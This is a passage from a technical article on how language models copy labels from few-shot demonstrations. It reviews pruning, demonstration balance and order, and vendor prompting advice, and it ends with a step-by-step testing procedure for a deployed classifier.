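If the copied answer leads by 0.05 with the neuron off and by 0.25 with it fully on, the score is about 0.20. The score is less specific than it should be because it takes the absolute value. Each prompt contains two wrong counts, and the model may give one of them a lower probability than the right answer. A neuron that widens the right answer's lead over that count also gets a high score.

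Ali and colleagues rescaled each neuron's scores, averaged them over the prompts, and set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. They tried removing 1% to 10% of the neurons in one layer at a time, and kept the layer and percentage that gave the best vowel-counting accuracy on another 100 prompts. They then used the pruned model on other tasks without further adjustment.

Most of those tasks transform words or recall facts. The table gives average accuracy on four of them (three that change the form of a verb and one that gives the plural of a noun), with and without a written description of the task.

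| Model and demonstrations | Unpruned | Unpruned, description | Pruned | Pruned, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, two | 31% | 35% | 44% | 45% |
| Bloom 560M, two | 42% | 46% | 53% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B, one | 68% | 70% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B, two | 85% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B, four | 89% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

These tasks are favourable to the method, because copying from the prompt is nearly always wrong in them, unlike in classification.

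The gains on sentiment were smaller where Ali and colleagues give exact figures. On SST-2, pruning raised Llama 2 7B's score from 88.1% to 89.8% with two balanced demonstrations, from 92.0% to 92.2% with four, and from 92.4% to 92.6% with six. Ali and colleagues report that pruning also improved Llama 2 on SST-5, which has five sentiment labels. SST-5 is the better test because one to four demonstrations leave at least one label out of the prompt, and copying can then prevent the model from giving that label.

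It is harder to say whether the pruned models improved because they copied less. On an object-counting task with four demonstrations, copying errors fell from 24% to 15% of Llama 3 8B's errors after pruning, but Ali and colleagues don't report copying errors for SST-2 or SST-5. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons usually brought little or no improvement, so the choice of neurons mattered.

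Some evidence suggests that pruning also improves task recognition. Ali and colleagues took the internal summary of the task that a model forms from its demonstrations and inserted it into a run without demonstrations. Summaries from pruned models led to more correct answers than those from unpruned models, even though the model had no demonstrations to copy from. Pruning left ordinary copying almost unchanged. An instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model averaged 98.4% on tests of finding and repeating facts in long texts before pruning and 98.2% afterwards. Ali and colleagues did not remove induction heads, and the heads' measured contribution rose slightly after pruning.

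So the pruned neurons may interfere with working out the task, and a model may copy labels when it hasn't worked the task out. A planted-label test on sentiment prompts before and after pruning would show whether pruning makes the model copy a misleading neighbour's label less often. Pruning also makes some models worse at predicting ordinary text. Llama 3 8B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next word, rose by 12%, while most of the other models' rose by less than 2%.

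### Changing the prompt

People who use a model through a company's interface usually can't prune it and may not see its probabilities, but they can choose the demonstrations.

Balanced labels matter less than the early GPT-3 results suggested. Reif and Schwartz varied the label counts among eight demonstrations on 197 two-class tasks, using Llama 2 and Mistral models. Performance and bias changed little until seven or eight of the labels were the same. Balancing randomly chosen demonstrations is an easy precaution, but it does not guarantee unbiased predictions. In Guo and Yuan's tests, one label often dominated the predictions even when the prompt was balanced. For retrieved demonstrations, the available results favour leaving the label counts unchanged.

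The order of the demonstrations can strongly affect a model's answers, but no order is best everywhere. With one negative and one positive review, the small GPT-3 scored 88.5% when the positive came last and 51.3% when it came first. Guo and Yuan found that the diffusion model iLLaDA answered "clean" 43% of the time when "clean" and "toxic" alternated, but only 1% of the time when they came in pairs. With "positive" and "negative", one label dominated in 77 of 111 alternating conditions and 21 of 41 paired ones. A developer could run several orders and take the most common answer. This should cancel a preference for the last position but not one for a particular word, though none of these studies tested it. Batch calibration made PaLM 2-S much less sensitive to order on one inference task.

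Changing the label of the last demonstration is useful for diagnosis but not as a remedy. Liu's corrective last demonstration worked only because its label was the correct one for every query, which a developer doesn't know.

Removing examples that nearly duplicate the query should reduce copying, but it also removes close matches like those that helped the models in Mishra and colleagues' study. A more selective rule would remove near-duplicates only when their labels disagree, as with the identical protest reports in that study. The effect of this rule on few-shot accuracy is untested. Replacing labels with synonyms reduced copying in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, but those demonstrations had random labels, so the gain may be smaller with correct ones.

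Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* warns that "Too many examples can cause the model to overfit", but it gives no number or measurements and recommends experimenting. The evidence doesn't support a general rule of using fewer demonstrations. In Reif and Schwartz's tests, differences in accuracy between classes shrank as the number rose to eight and then levelled off. Ali and colleagues found that pruning helped less as they increased the number to 64, which they take as a sign that copying becomes less of a problem. But some vision-language models did worst with many demonstrations, and reasoning models lost more accuracy with three worked examples than with one.

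Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises that examples should "vary enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns", and also that they should closely mirror the actual use. These two goals can conflict for a classifier, because the demonstrations that best match a query are also the ones a model copies from most. Varied demonstrations helped in Malu and colleagues' experiments, but there they were part of training. Reif and Schwartz's results show that the choice of demonstrations matters. With five random sets of eight, Llama 2 7B averaged an F1 of 0.57 using the best set for each task and 0.36 using the worst. The worst sets also gave the most uneven accuracy across classes, but these results don't show that variety caused the difference.

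Written instructions have better support. Google Cloud recommends always including them with examples, because a model may otherwise pick up unintended patterns. In tests by Long and colleagues, listing the permitted labels gave models much of the benefit of demonstrations, without any labelled texts to copy from. Mishra and colleagues found that category definitions made models less likely to follow swapped labels. Anthropic recommends using its API to restrict a classifier's output to a fixed list of labels. Demonstrations then no longer have to show the answer format, and they may add nothing else.

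### A test procedure for a deployed classifier

A developer can find out which of these problems a classifier has by combining tests from earlier sections. The combination is untested, but each test has been useful in at least one study.

1. Set aside about 400 labelled texts that are not in the pool of demonstrations. If possible, take them from senders or documents that the pool doesn't include, since demonstrations from the query's own source can inflate the gain from retrieval. List the permitted labels in every prompt.
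2. Classify each text with no demonstrations, with several random sets, and with retrieved demonstrations. Also take a nearest-neighbour vote among the same retrieved demonstrations, without the model.
3. Compare the answers text by text. Count those that the demonstrations correct and those that they spoil, and calculate accuracy separately for each class. Run one prompt twice to see how many answers change by chance.
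4. Plant a wrong label on the nearest demonstration and measure its effect. Then exchange two labels throughout the demonstrations and measure the switch rate.
5. Put the same demonstrations in several random orders. Count the texts whose answers change, and check how often the answer matches the last label compared with what its accuracy would predict.

Suppose accuracy on 400 test inputs is 80% with no demonstrations, 81% with random ones and 87% with retrieved ones, while a vote among the retrieved demonstrations' labels scores 86%. Retrieval then gives 28 more correct answers than using no demonstrations. If it corrected 44 answers and spoiled 16, the gain is too large to attribute to chance, since 60 random changes would typically produce a net difference of about 8 in either direction. Removing the nearest demonstration from the prompts for the 16 spoiled answers would then test whether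 it had distracted the model.

The fourth step is needed because the one-point lead over the vote doesn't show whether the model is copying. If the planted label appears in 6% of answers before the change and 30% after it, one wrong label in the pool can mislead the model on about a quarter of the texts that retrieve it first, and checking the pool's labels is more urgent than calibration. If the rate hardly changes, the model is mostly reaching its answers in some other way.

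If one label dominates in every order, a general preference is more likely, and batch calibration or different label words are worth trying. Accuracy alone may not reveal this, because always giving the same label scores as well as guessing on a balanced test. Where the probabilities are available, the average margin is a quick check. Guo and Yuan flagged conditions in which it exceeded 3 nats in either direction. One label made up at least 80% of the answers in 92.5% of the flagged conditions, and these included 84.7% of all conditions with a label that dominant.

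If random demonstrations do no better than none and retrieval adds little, the simplest remedy is to leave the demonstrations out. A developer should repeat the comparison after changing the model, because the effects of calibration, label words and demonstration order all varied between models.
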